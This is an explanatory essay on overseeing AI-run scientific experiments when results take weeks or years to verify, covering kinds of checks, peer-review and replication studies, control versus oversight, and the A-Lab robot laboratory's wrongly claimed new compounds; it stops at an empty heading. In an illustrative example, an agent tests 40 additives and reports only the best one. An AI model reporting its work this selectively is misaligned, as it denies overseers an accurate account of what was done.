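# Human oversight of AI-run experiments with slow feedback

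## What slow results do to the oversight of AI-run experiments

In an AI-run experiment, a software agent does most of a scientist's work. It chooses the question or the method, runs the experiment, analyses the data and reports the result. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system based on a large language model, with a goal and the tools to pursue it. Such an agent can break the goal into steps, call databases and write code that operates robots. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, counts a system as an autonomous research agent if the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action in at least one stage of the research. Many systems make that choice in only one stage, so "AI-run" is a matter of degree.

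People who oversee AI-run experiments need to find out whether the results are right and act on what they find. An agent can design an experiment and write it up in hours, but a trustworthy verdict on the result may take weeks or years. The verification delay is the time between the reported result and that verdict.

In October 2026, the company Molecule.one combined Google's model Gemini 4 Argon with its own platform, Maria, to find a reaction that removes one nitrogen atom from a molecule and so links two common molecular parts. According to *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026), a news report that relays the company's account, work began on 2 October and the system had an idea within three days. On 12 October it planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes. Chemists checked and adjusted the plan, but most of the first experiments failed because two of the starting substances were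 incompatible. Neither the chemists nor the AI had noticed this before the experiments were run. One experiment that happened to lack the problem ingredient worked, a second series produced the wanted compound in 37 of 96 attempts, and by 1 November the researchers had confirmed that the reaction works on a wide range of materials. Planning the experiments therefore took half an hour of a month-long project.

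### Waiting for the world and waiting for a checker

Mathematics can provide fast feedback. An agent can write a proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step, and get the result within minutes. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts this nearly effortless verification with biomedicine, where feedback is sparse, delayed and noisy. Cells take time to grow. New materials have to be made and measured, and even then the results may not hold up. The correction to results from A-Lab, a robot laboratory, came two years after they appeared. Doctors have to follow patients for months or years to see a drug's effect.

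The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before the team had published the answer, Penadés gave the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent. Within two days it returned five hypotheses, with the team's own at the top. This is impressive as idea generation, but Penadés could recognise the right answer on sight only because the team had already done the slow laboratory work. Anyone else would have had five plausible hypotheses without knowing which was right.

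The delay has two causes, which need different remedies. The first is the experiment itself, since the culture needs two weeks whoever is watching it. The second is checking, which includes reading, rerunning, arguing, and waiting until somebody is free to do these things. Suppose a verdict takes 30 days, 21 for cells to grow and 9 for people to check the result. Tripling the number of checkers might cut the nine days to three, if the work divides neatly, and so reduce the total to 24 days, but adding more checkers can't bring it below 21. Extra incubators can't either, because they let a laboratory run more tests at once without finishing any of them sooner. Google DeepMind, which is investing in automated laboratories, concedes that they face the same limit, because robots can take over labour but can't speed up reactions or cell growth.

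Unlike growth, the work of checking results can pile up. If an agent reports 20 results a day and the checkers finish 15, the backlog grows by five a day. After 30 days, 150 results are waiting, and the next one must wait ten days to be checked. More checkers are the right remedy for this backlog. Mathematics has the same problem, even though there is no physical process to wait for. Thang Luong, who led work on a proof-writing agent at Google DeepMind, warns of "proof indigestion", with AI producing results faster than people can review them.

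There is little data on how working scientists experience this, but some comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026). The study, by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, includes a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Some 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection.

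In the same survey, 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saving on checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, Codreanu told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. For somebody who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found similar behaviour in over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on the output, to clarify, check or revise it, after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request called for more expertise.

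Codreanu and colleagues recruited scientists through online panels, which may overrepresent heavy users of AI, and the answers are the scientists' own impressions. Codreanu acknowledged in an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey did not examine the quality of the waiting hypotheses, so a longer backlog could mean more good ideas or just more ideas. The survey also mostly concerns scientists who use AI as a helper. Agents that run whole experiments would presumably lengthen the queue faster, but the survey doesn't measure that. The two causes are also harder to separate in practice than in the arithmetic above. Gamble points out that in the physical sciences, checking a model's prediction means running the experiment, so a scientist who complains about time spent on verification may be complaining about how long experiments take, the workload,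 or both.

### Four ways to check one result

"Checking" covers several activities that can reveal different things. In an invented example, an agent is looking for an additive that makes a line of cells grow faster. It runs a robot, waits 14 days, counts the cells by camera, and reports that additive 17 raises the count by 30%. If the additive were useless, chance alone would produce a difference that large in only 5% of tests.

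Review means judging a result by reading the paper, code, data or logs that its producer supplies. A biologist who reads the agent's report might notice that it describes no untreated dishes for comparison, or that 30% is implausible for this kind of cell. But if the report mentions only additive 17, the biologist cannot tell from it that the agent tried 40 additives and wrote up the best one. The omission matters because even if none of the 40 does anything, about two will pass a 5% threshold by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is 87%.

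A process audit also reviews the step-by-step record of what the agent did. An auditor would see the other 39 additives in the log, and might also find that the agent dropped two inconvenient dishes or that the dishes with additive 17 stood on the warmest shelf. An auditor cannot find what nobody recorded, such as a mislabelled bottle, and often there is no adequate record. Ding and colleagues classified 24 working systems, mostly in computational research. Of these, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) needed to reproduce a run.

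In a reproduction, someone runs the same code or analysis again on the same data. This would catch a bug in the script that turned a 3% difference into 30%, or a figure in the report that the code does not produce. But if a camera counted debris as cells, the rerun would start from the same bad counts and reach the same wrong answer. This is a correlated error, a mistake that two checks share because they rely on the same data, assumptions or model.

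Replication tests the claim again with new data, new samples or a new implementation, made by someone other than the first producer. For example, a second laboratory buys its own additive, grows its own cells, counts them with its own instrument and finds a difference of 2%. Replication is the only one of the four checks that could expose the mislabelled bottle and the bad camera, and it would probably also expose the lucky pick from 40. But it gives little indication of which fault was to blame. The second laboratory may also have made a mistake, or its cells may really behave differently, so a single failed replication leaves some doubt about both the original result and the replication.

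Replication also takes at least another 14 days, because the laboratory has to wait for the result again. The other three checks require only labour, so with enough people a laboratory could finish them in an afternoon.

### How much work rests on an unverified result

The agent can keep working while it waits for a result to be verified. If it takes *r* steps a day that depend on that result, and verification takes *D* days, it will have taken *r × D* steps before anyone knows whether the result is right. At 20 steps a day and a delay of 30 days, that is 600 steps.

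A negative verdict undermines only the work that depends on the result. Suppose the agent accepts additive 17, tunes its dose, combines it with other additives, and then designs a new growth medium around the best combination. If additive 17 does nothing, all of that work rests on a mistake. Now suppose the agent instead spends the month testing 600 unrelated compounds, one to a dish. There are still 600 results without a verdict, but a wrong reading on one dish doesn't affect the others. The exception is when the same faulty camera counted all of them, because the results then depend on each other through the equipment even though no step used another's output. A practical test is to ask which later steps somebody would have to redo if the verdict came back negative. Often it's only some of them. For example, a better pipetting routine that the agent developed along the way is still useful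 if additive 17 fails.

So *r × D* counts the steps at risk, which is an upper limit on the loss, not a forecast. If the first result has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 60 steps, but the laboratory will lose either nothing or all 600. Later steps can also go wrong by themselves. If each of the 600 has an independent 0.1% chance of a serious, unnoticed error, the whole chain has about a 55% chance of being sound. At 1% per step, that chance drops to about 0.2%. Real chains do somewhat better, because later work sometimes reveals an earlier mistake. For example, a dose experiment on a useless additive should show no effect of dose, and somebody may notice.

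An agent can take 20 dependent steps a day only if each step returns something quickly enough to guide the next one. If it had to wait 14 days for every cell count, it would manage about two dependent steps in a month. Large values of *r × D* therefore arise mainly where the agent works from a fast signal while the result that matters comes slowly. Such a signal is called a proxy measure, because it stands in for a quantity that is slow or impossible to measure. A cell count on day 2, for example, might serve as a proxy for the count on day 14. If the proxy is good, people can judge the work sooner, which cuts the exposed work at 20 steps a day from 280 steps to 40. If early growth is a poor predictor of later growth, the agent will spend the 14 days getting better at increasing early growth, which is the wrong target.

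How much the exposed steps matter also depends on autonomy and reversibility. Autonomy is the number and kind of steps an agent may take before a person must approve. Reversibility is whether people can undo an action's effects, how long they have to do so, and how much effort or money it takes. Six hundred simulations built on an error use up computing time, but somebody can delete them. Thawing the last frozen sample or giving a patient a drug is a single step that can't be undone. Other actions can be undone for a limited time before they become permanent. Keeping a choice open therefore has a value of its own, called option value.

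### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues for separating oversight from control, although people loosely use "oversight" for everything humans do to keep AI systems in check. The paper uses "control" for measures taken before or during an operation to prevent failures, such as a lock that keeps the agent's robot out of the sample freezer. Oversight takes place afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against future ones. An example is a second laboratory replicating the experiment three months later.

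The boundary between control and oversight depends partly on what one counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood use the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end, which can be described as a production process plus separate oversight or as a single system that includes the inspector. This choice has practical consequences for experiments. If a laboratory lets nobody build on a result until a replication is done, the replication prevents failures and works as control. If the agent carries on in the meantime, the same replication can only uncover a failure that is already 600 steps old. The first arrangement is safer, but it gives up most of the speed that the laboratory bought the agent for.

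Slow results make the prerequisites for both control and oversight harder to meet. Control needs either limits that can be defined in advance or a person able to judge on the spot. Oversight needs an ability to detect failures, and Manheim and Homewood note that auditing a log for past errors works only if the audit can establish what happened. They are also wary of the common compromise of having a "human in the loop" approve each action, arguing that the approval is a veneer over an automatic process if the design leaves no room for that person's own judgement. A long verification delay can produce the same outcome even in a well-meant design. A person asked to approve step 300 knows no more than the agent does about whether the result at step 1 was right, and can only review it again. The person can still judge the kind of action proposed, for instance whether it uses up a sample that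 the laboratory cannot replace. A rule that lets the agent run any simulation but requires a signature before it accesses the freezer therefore works from the first day, before any results have been verified.

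## What peer review and replication catch in human science

Scientists check each other's work through peer review and replication, and some have run experiments on these checks. The experiments measure how many errors competent people find by reading a paper, and how often repeating a published study gives the same result. These measurements provide a baseline for human oversight of AI agents.

### Planted errors

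The most direct test of peer review is to put known errors into a manuscript and count how many the reviewers report. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, put eight errors into a paper and received reports from 221 reviewers, about half of those they had asked. The average report mentioned two of the errors, and no reviewer spotted more than five, according to the research survey *The Peer Review Process*. The study was mainly meant to test whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote the paper, or when they have to sign their reports, but neither condition changed how many errors they found.

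In 2008 Schroter and colleagues reported a larger trial with reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They added nine major and five minor errors to each of three genuine reports of randomised trials. They approached 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers read each report and found, on average, between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors. The average stayed at or below three even though, after the first report, some reviewers had taken a full day of training and others had worked through a training package by themselves. In a separate study with a fictitious manuscript, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among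 Peer Reviewers*.

These counts may understate what reviewers notice, because a reviewer who has found two fatal errors has enough reason to reject the paper and little reason to list more. Journals also use more than one reviewer. If each reviewer finds 29% of the major errors (2.6 out of nine) and reviewers miss errors independently, three reviewers together will find about 64%.

But some errors are harder to see than others, and this makes extra reviewers less useful. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of the errors are visible to a careful reader and the other half are invisible to everybody. A reviewer who finds 58% of the visible errors finds 29% of all errors on average. Three such reviewers together find 46%, and no number of them can find more than 50%. The planted-error studies can't show what share of real errors is invisible, because the researchers planted errors that a reader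 could in principle find in the text. The 39 unreported additives in the earlier example would be among the invisible errors.

### Two committees for the same papers

Another way to test review is to run it twice. Cortes and Lawrence did this in 2014 as programme chairs of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They split the reviewers at random into two committees, which independently judged the same 170 of the 1,678 submissions. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of these papers, and the second rejected about half of those that the first accepted.

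By 2021 the conference had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that its decisions had become more arbitrary. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the trial with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers, and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). This time the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Two committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. Review therefore produced about a third less disagreement than chance, and the growth of the conference had made it neither better nor worse. The organisers had kept pace by recruiting a programme committee of more than 9,000 people for about 9,100 submissions.

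The 23% disagreement rate understates how inconsistent the acceptances were, because most of the agreement concerned papers that both committees rejected or that the writers withdrew. The two committees issued 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper. An accepted paper therefore had about an even chance of failing a second review. The committees agreed least on which papers to choose for special presentation. One chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

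Much of this disagreement is about taste. Conference reviewers judge whether a paper is interesting as well as whether it is right, and Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in recommendations to subjective opinion. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about the split decisions and got answers on 99 papers. In 48% of the answers, the senior reviewer said that the paper was borderline and that the committees did not really disagree. A person overseeing an agent's experiment can leave out judgments of taste, because they only need to judge whether the result is right.

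In some of the split cases, though, one committee had found a wrong proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted because the other had found what they considered a fatal flaw. With a single committee, all four could have appeared at the conference, one of them as a highlighted paper. The trial could not detect flaws that both committees missed, so it measures how consistent review is and gives only a hint of how accurate it is. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites both trials as a reason not to rely on blind review when judging papers written by AI.

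### Three replication programmes

Replication gives more direct evidence about whether a result is right, and researchers have tried it on a large scale several times. The best-known early programme, the Open Science Collaboration, published its results in 2015. The psychologist Brian Nosek and colleagues replicated 100 psychology papers and matched the original results in only 39% of cases (The New York Times, 2026).

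Between 2013 and 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments on cells and mice from 53 influential papers. It finished 50, from 23 papers. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains what happened to the rest. The team dropped 83 experiments after corresponding with the original authors. It sent plans for 97 to the journal *eLife*, where experts reviewed them before laboratory work began, and the journal accepted plans covering 87. Laboratories started 76 of the experiments, but 26 of those never reached a result.

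The main obstacle was missing information. None of the 193 experiments had a description complete enough for the team to write a protocol without asking questions. The original data were public for four experiments, and for 68% the team could obtain no data, even on request. For 136 experiments, the team needed cells, antibodies or other materials that nobody sold, and the original authors offered to share them for 94. One laboratory agreed to send a plasmid (a small ring of DNA), but the two institutions had still not completed the transfer agreement after more than a year, so the team rebuilt the plasmid.

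Each completed experiment cost about $53,000, and a replication took 197 weeks on average from choosing the paper to publishing the result. Laboratory work accounted for 90 of those weeks. The other 107 went on designing the experiment, having the plan reviewed, preparing materials, analysing the data, writing, and a final review. More staff or better records could have shortened these other stages, which made up more than half of the delay. Even the laboratory work included a good deal of troubleshooting, because laboratories had to change about two thirds of the protocols once they had started.

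A companion paper, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021), reports the results. Many experiments measured several things, so the 50 experiments yielded 158 effects. The team assessed the 112 effects with suitable data against five criteria and counted a replication as a success if it met at least three. By that standard, 46% succeeded. The rate was 40% where the original paper had reported an effect and 80% where it had reported none. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original papers. Still, 79% of the positive effects were in the same direction as in the original papers, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The original papers had therefore found some real effects, but had probably overstated many of them.

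SCORE, the newest large programme, covers the social and behavioural sciences. It was funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and involved 865 researchers between 2019 and 2026. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, started from 3,900 papers, of which 1,500 were eligible for replication. Teams began replicating 198 and finished 164. In 49% of the papers, the replication found a statistically significant result that matched the original pattern. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

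*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that SCORE also tested checks that reuse the original data, on papers from the same pool. Its researchers could get data for only 24% of 600 papers. They reran the original analysis for 143 papers and got at least roughly the published result for 74% of them, or 91% of those with shared data and code. For another 100 papers, independent analysts used the same data but chose their own methods, and 74% of their analyses reached the original conclusion. How a paper did on one check was only weakly related to how it did on another, so a successful reproduction is a poor substitute for a replication.

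The three programmes, with success rates between 39% and 49%, only partly confirm each other because they aren't fully independent. Nosek helped to lead all three, and the last two share much of their method, including plans that experts reviewed in advance. The drug companies Amgen and Bayer, which had no part in this work, reported even lower rates, 11% and 25%, when they tried to repeat promising findings, but they published almost nothing about how they had done it.

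### What a failed replication leaves open

A failed replication suggests that the original claim is wrong but doesn't prove it. The replication may, for example, have been too small. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The cancer project aimed for at least 80% power to detect the effect reported in the original paper. At exactly 80%, it would miss one in five real effects of that size. Published effects tend to be too large, because journals prefer striking results. If the real effect is half the published size, 80% power falls to about 29%, and most replications of a true claim will fail.

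SCORE had much larger samples, with a median power of 99.6%. But the same arithmetic gives a power of about 45% for an effect two fifths of the original size, which is roughly what the median replication found. Some of SCORE's failures may therefore be real effects that are much smaller than originally reported. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 published measures to the same replications, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%.

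Conditions may also have changed since the original study. Tyner and colleagues ask how to replicate, today, a 2009 study that showed Americans a picture or mention of President Obama. A replication could defensibly use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice implies a different theory of why the original study worked. In the cancer project, one team tested a drug on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, using somewhat different cell lines from those in the original paper. Reviewers of the plan raised no concern about this. When the effect failed to appear, reviewers pointed to the cell lines as the likely reason and asked the team to call the result inconclusive. The team refused, but discussed the possibility in its paper. The reviewers may have been right, but nobody had tested their explanation, and people who already know the outcome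 can nearly always find some difference to explain it.

A third possibility is that the replicators lacked know-how that the original laboratory never wrote down. In one cancer experiment, at least 80% of the tumour cells had to carry an added gene before the real test could begin. The replication team got new cells and followed the original laboratory's suggestions, but could not reach 80% and eventually gave up. The team never got to test the original claim, so the failure is little evidence for or against it. A step may have been missing from the protocol, or the original procedure may not work as described.

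The cancer project's team rated the original authors very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. One group sent its raw data, its tumour cells and a detailed protocol, along with an extra test that it had left out of its paper. For 32% of the experiments, the original authors were no help or never replied. Some questioned the value of replication and declined to assist. One answered a request for details by saying that the laboratory had used "a standard procedure".

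Critics of the psychology project argued that its replicators may have lacked the know-how to run the original studies. Ebersole and colleagues tested this by repeating some of the disputed replications with both the first replicators' protocol and a revised one that experts and original authors had reviewed. Errington and colleagues report that the revised protocol did no better. In their own cancer data, replications also did not consistently succeed more often when the original authors had shared materials or given better explanations. Lost know-how therefore seems to be a weak general explanation for failures, though it could still be the right one in a particular case. After dozens of replications, Errington and colleagues claim "definitive understanding of precisely zero of the original findings".

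### The two checks by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much passing peer review should change the probability that a claim is true. The numbers here are invented, because nobody has measured all the quantities the calculation requires. Suppose reviewers assess 1,000 claims, half of them true, and pass 90% of the true claims and 60% of the false ones. They pass 450 true claims and 300 false ones, so passing review raises the probability that a claim is true only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.60.

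Suppose that 500 of 1,000 claims are true, and that replication succeeds for 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. It succeeds for 400 true claims and 25 false ones, so a success raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.5 to 0.94. It fails for 100 true claims and 475 false ones, so a failure lowers that probability to 0.17.

With these numbers, a rejection by reviewers lowers the probability that a claim is true to 0.20, almost as far as a failed replication does. But reviewers reject only 200 of the 500 false claims, while 475 of them fail to replicate. A rejection is therefore more informative than an acceptance.

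A second reviewer helps only if that person notices different things. If both reviewers have exactly the same blind spots, every false claim that passes the first will also pass the second, and the probability that an approved claim is true stays at 0.60. Two people with the same training may come close to this, as may two copies of one AI model. If the reviewers err independently, two approvals raise the probability to 0.69. Matching one successful replication would take approvals from seven independent reviewers, and requiring all seven would reject about half of the true claims.

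Replication can also suffer from correlated error. Suppose that 30% of the false claims rest on a flaw that the replication repeats, such as a faulty instrument that both laboratories use, and that these claims replicate as often as true ones. A successful replication then raises the probability that a claim is true only to 0.74.

| Evidence (invented numbers, half of all claims true) | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Probability that a passing claim is true |
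|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Two reviewers with the same blind spots | 90% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Two independent reviewers | 81% | 36% | 0.69 |
| One replication | 80% | 5% | 0.94 |
| One replication that repeats 30% of the flaws | 80% | 27.5% | 0.74 |

With the simple replication numbers, 42.5% of all replications succeed, which is close to what the large programmes found. This match doesn't confirm the numbers, because others would fit about as well. If 90% of claims were true and replication detected only 47% of them, about 43% of replications would succeed, and a claim that failed to replicate would still have an 83% chance of being true. We therefore can't tell from the success rate alone whether researchers publish many false claims or replicators miss many true ones.

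Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that selects which treatments deserve a clinical trial. The cancer project's replications suggest that many of the findings selected this way don't hold up, but they don't show how often real effects are rejected.

### Choosing what to replicate

At $53,000 and nearly four years each, nobody can replicate everything. A claim is worth replicating when

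*p × c × L > C + W*

where *p* is the chance that the claim is wrong, *c* is the chance that the replication would expose the error, *L* is the loss if the error stands, *C* is the cost of the replication and *W* is the cost of waiting for it. Suppose a claim has passed review, so that *p* is 0.4, and *c* is 0.95, as in the invented numbers above. With the cancer project's $53,000 for *C*, and ignoring the wait, replication pays if the loss would exceed about $139,000.

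A less doubtful claim can deserve replication first if more money depends on it. A claim with a 40% chance of being wrong and $100,000 depending on it justifies spending up to $38,000 on replication. One with only a 2% chance of being wrong, but $10 million depending on it, justifies up to $190,000. Errington and colleagues argue similarly for concentrating on influential work, since only a small part of the literature has much effect on what other scientists do or what funders pay for. The loss from a wrong claim can be very large in medicine. The ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs for the nerve disease ALS in a mouse model in which earlier researchers had reported benefits, and found that none worked. Eight had already failed in clinical trials, which cost millions and involved thousands of patients.

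People can estimate *p* fairly well. In SCORE, two groups of human forecasters predicted which claims would replicate, with 76% and 78% accuracy on their best measures. Three automated systems gave no consistently useful predictions. Findings with weak initial evidence are less likely to replicate. The value of *c* depends on how different the second experiment is from the first, so using a different instrument may help more than a larger sample.

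By the same rule, review should usually come first. With the numbers above, a reviewer catches only 40% of false claims, but a review may cost a few hundred dollars and take an afternoon, so it is worthwhile even when little is at stake. For purely computational claims, AI agents that rerun published research may also lower *C*.

The formula leaves out false alarms. Of the claims that have passed review, 60% are true, and a fifth of those will fail to replicate, so a replication has a 12% chance of wrongly counting against a true claim. If a laboratory would abandon a valuable line of work after one failure, the formula should count this risk against replicating. The laboratory can reduce the risk by replicating again. In the example that started from even odds, a second independent failure lowers the probability that the claim is true from 0.17 to 0.04.

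*W* depends on what people do while they wait for the verdict. If they stop work, *W* is the value of the work they would have done. If they carry on, *W* may be close to zero, but *L* should include only the losses that the verdict arrives in time to prevent. A four-year replication could still stop a clinical trial that is five years away. But if an agent takes 20 steps a day that rely on the claim, nearly all of the loss would happen before the replication finished. For such an agent, a small replication that takes two weeks may be worth more than a thorough one that takes four years.

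## A-Lab: a robot laboratory's results and their two-year correction

A-Lab, a robot laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, mixes and heats powders to make inorganic compounds, a class that includes ceramics and battery electrodes. It then identifies each product with an eight-minute X-ray measurement. In November 2023 its builders announced in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, a claim they corrected in January 2026. A-Lab is run by several specialised programs rather than one large language model, but they choose the next experiment without human approval and decide whether the last one worked.

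### From a predicted compound to a new recipe

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how A-Lab works. The team first chose target compounds from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. It took entries marked "theoretical", meaning they were not in the main catalogue of measured crystals, and kept those that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. It then dropped compounds that contained rare or toxic elements or would react with air, and picked targets whose ingredients were easy to get.

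For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposes up to five recipes, and a second model proposes a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them for four hours, grind the product and X-ray it. Software then identifies the crystals in the powder and their proportions. If the target makes up more than half of the powder, A-Lab moves on. Otherwise, another program works out which ingredients reacted with each other and proposes a recipe that avoids the unhelpful reactions.

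One target was CaFe₂P₂O₉, a compound of calcium, iron, phosphorus and oxygen. The first four recipes produced glassy samples at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C all four produced the same two phosphates, which had little tendency to combine into the target because doing so would release very little energy. A-Lab tried other ingredients and found a set that formed a different intermediate, which would release almost ten times as much energy when it reacted to form the target. At 1,000 °C this recipe gave a powder that was 75% target.

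A-Lab ran 353 experiments in the 17 days, or about 21 a day. The original paper reported success for 41 of 58 targets (71%). Staff made two more by hand, one by regrinding and reheating the powder and the other by using a higher temperature, which brought the total to 43.

### How a fitting program can report a success wrongly

Everything in this loop depends on the software's reading of the X-ray measurement. In a crystal, the same arrangement of atoms repeats in every direction, so the atoms form evenly spaced layers. X-rays that scatter from successive layers reinforce each other only at angles where

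*2d sin θ = λ*

Here *d* is the distance between layers, *λ* is the wavelength of the X-rays and *θ* is the angle between the beam and the layers. A powder contains tiny crystals pointing in all directions, so the machine records a row of peaks, usually plotted against 2*θ*. The peaks' positions depend on the layer spacing, and their heights depend on which atoms are where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

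To identify a powder, chemists use Rietveld refinement. They start with a model crystal, calculate the diffraction pattern it would produce, and adjust the model until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. They can stretch the crystal slightly, broaden the peaks, or add a second crystal and vary the proportions. A number called the residual measures the remaining mismatch.

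A low residual shows that a model fits, but another model might fit as well or better. If nobody has tried the right crystal, the program will return the wrong one that fits best. Two different crystals can also have almost the same pattern, particularly if they differ only in the positions of elements with similar numbers of electrons. A model with many adjustable quantities can fit a pattern fairly well even when it is wrong.

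A-Lab's software was vulnerable to all of this. A neural network made the first identification by a vote among 100 versions of itself, each with a random half of its connections switched off. But all 100 versions had learned from the same examples, so an error in those examples could cause mistakes in all of them. A second program then did the refinement. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from one compound, and rewarded it for lowering the residual. It did well on three test mixtures of two known powders, but its training did not reward it for looking for a rival explanation. For the targets, the software had only the computed structures for comparison, because the team had withheld earlier experimental reports.

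Those computed structures leave out compositional disorder, which occurs in many real crystals when two elements share the same set of positions at random. For example, sodium and potassium can mix freely in a crystal of salt. The usual calculations can't handle a position that is half sodium and half potassium, so the Materials Project lists only ordered crystals, in which every element has its own positions. A disordered crystal that chemists have known for decades can therefore appear in the database as an ordered version marked as theoretical.

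### The critique

Soon after the paper appeared, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, posted concerns about it on X. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton University, then proposed a fuller analysis, according to Chemistry World (2024). They and their colleagues published it in March 2024, 99 days after the original paper. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concludes that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

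They examined all 43 compounds and tabulated the errors for 36, the ones in which the target supposedly made up more than half of the powder. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

- In 18 cases the fit was so poor, often missing strong peaks altogether, that it proved nothing about what the powder contained.
- In eight, the crystal model used for the fit was not the predicted one. The team had replaced it with a disordered version.
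- In 24, the prediction was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the measurement showed that the atoms were ordered.
- In three, the identification was right but the compound was already in the catalogue of measured crystals.

Only CaFe₂P₂O₉, the compound that took the loop the most work to find, had none of these errors. But even this compound was no longer new when the paper appeared. Mineralogists had described it in 2023 as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, after the Berkeley team submitted its paper.

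The critics did not have the original measurements in digital form, so they traced the published plots with software. The software had trouble picking out the measured points, so they rebuilt these by adding the plotted fit to the plotted mismatch. They acknowledge that this lowered the quality of the data and that their own fits could be improved. Their argument also relies on the rule that nobody should infer a new compound when known ones explain the pattern. For some of the 43, they therefore showed only that the evidence for a new compound was missing, not that the powder contained something else.

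da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, present the episode as a warning about opaque AI systems. But opacity was not much of an obstacle here. The team had published its plots and crystal models, and a specialist could see from them that something was wrong without knowing how the neural network worked. *Nature*'s reviewers had nonetheless passed the paper, as the planted-error studies would lead one to expect.

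### One compound worked through

The critique discusses Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide with three magnesium atoms for each nickel atom. Its crystal is made of repeating cubes about 4.2 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), with metal atoms at the corners and in the middle of each face. In the predicted, ordered crystal, the corner atoms are nickel and the face atoms are magnesium. In a disordered crystal, each of these positions has a one in four chance of holding nickel.

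The difference should be visible in the X-ray pattern. In the ordered version, the crystal's layers, spaced half a cube apart, alternate between ones whose metal atoms are half nickel and ones whose metal atoms are all magnesium. In the disordered version, every layer has the same average mixture. Layers a full cube apart (*d* = 4.203 ångströms) would produce a peak at 2*θ* = 21.1° with the 1.541-ångström X-rays of A-Lab's machine, because sin *θ* is 0.183. At this angle, waves from the layers in between are exactly half a wavelength out of step, so they cancel the peak completely if all the layers are alike. If the layers alternate, the cancellation is incomplete and a peak remains. Nickel has more than twice as many electrons as magnesium, so the peak should be easy to see.

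The published pattern had no peak at 21.1°, so the metal atoms were disordered. Leeman and colleagues then estimated the composition from the width of the cube, which changes roughly in proportion to composition in mixtures of this kind (Vegard's law). The cube is 4.214 ångströms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, so a width of 4.203 corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in the recipe. The powder therefore contained the right elements in the right proportions, but as a disordered mixture that physicists had already made and described in 1992.

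People caused this error by changing the crystal model and keeping the original claim, so better software for fitting the data would not have prevented it. Mg₃NiO₄ was the compound that A-Lab had failed to make and that the staff got by regrinding and reheating the powder. The model supplied with the paper was the disordered one, which described the powder well but no longer represented the predicted compound.

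### The reply and the correction

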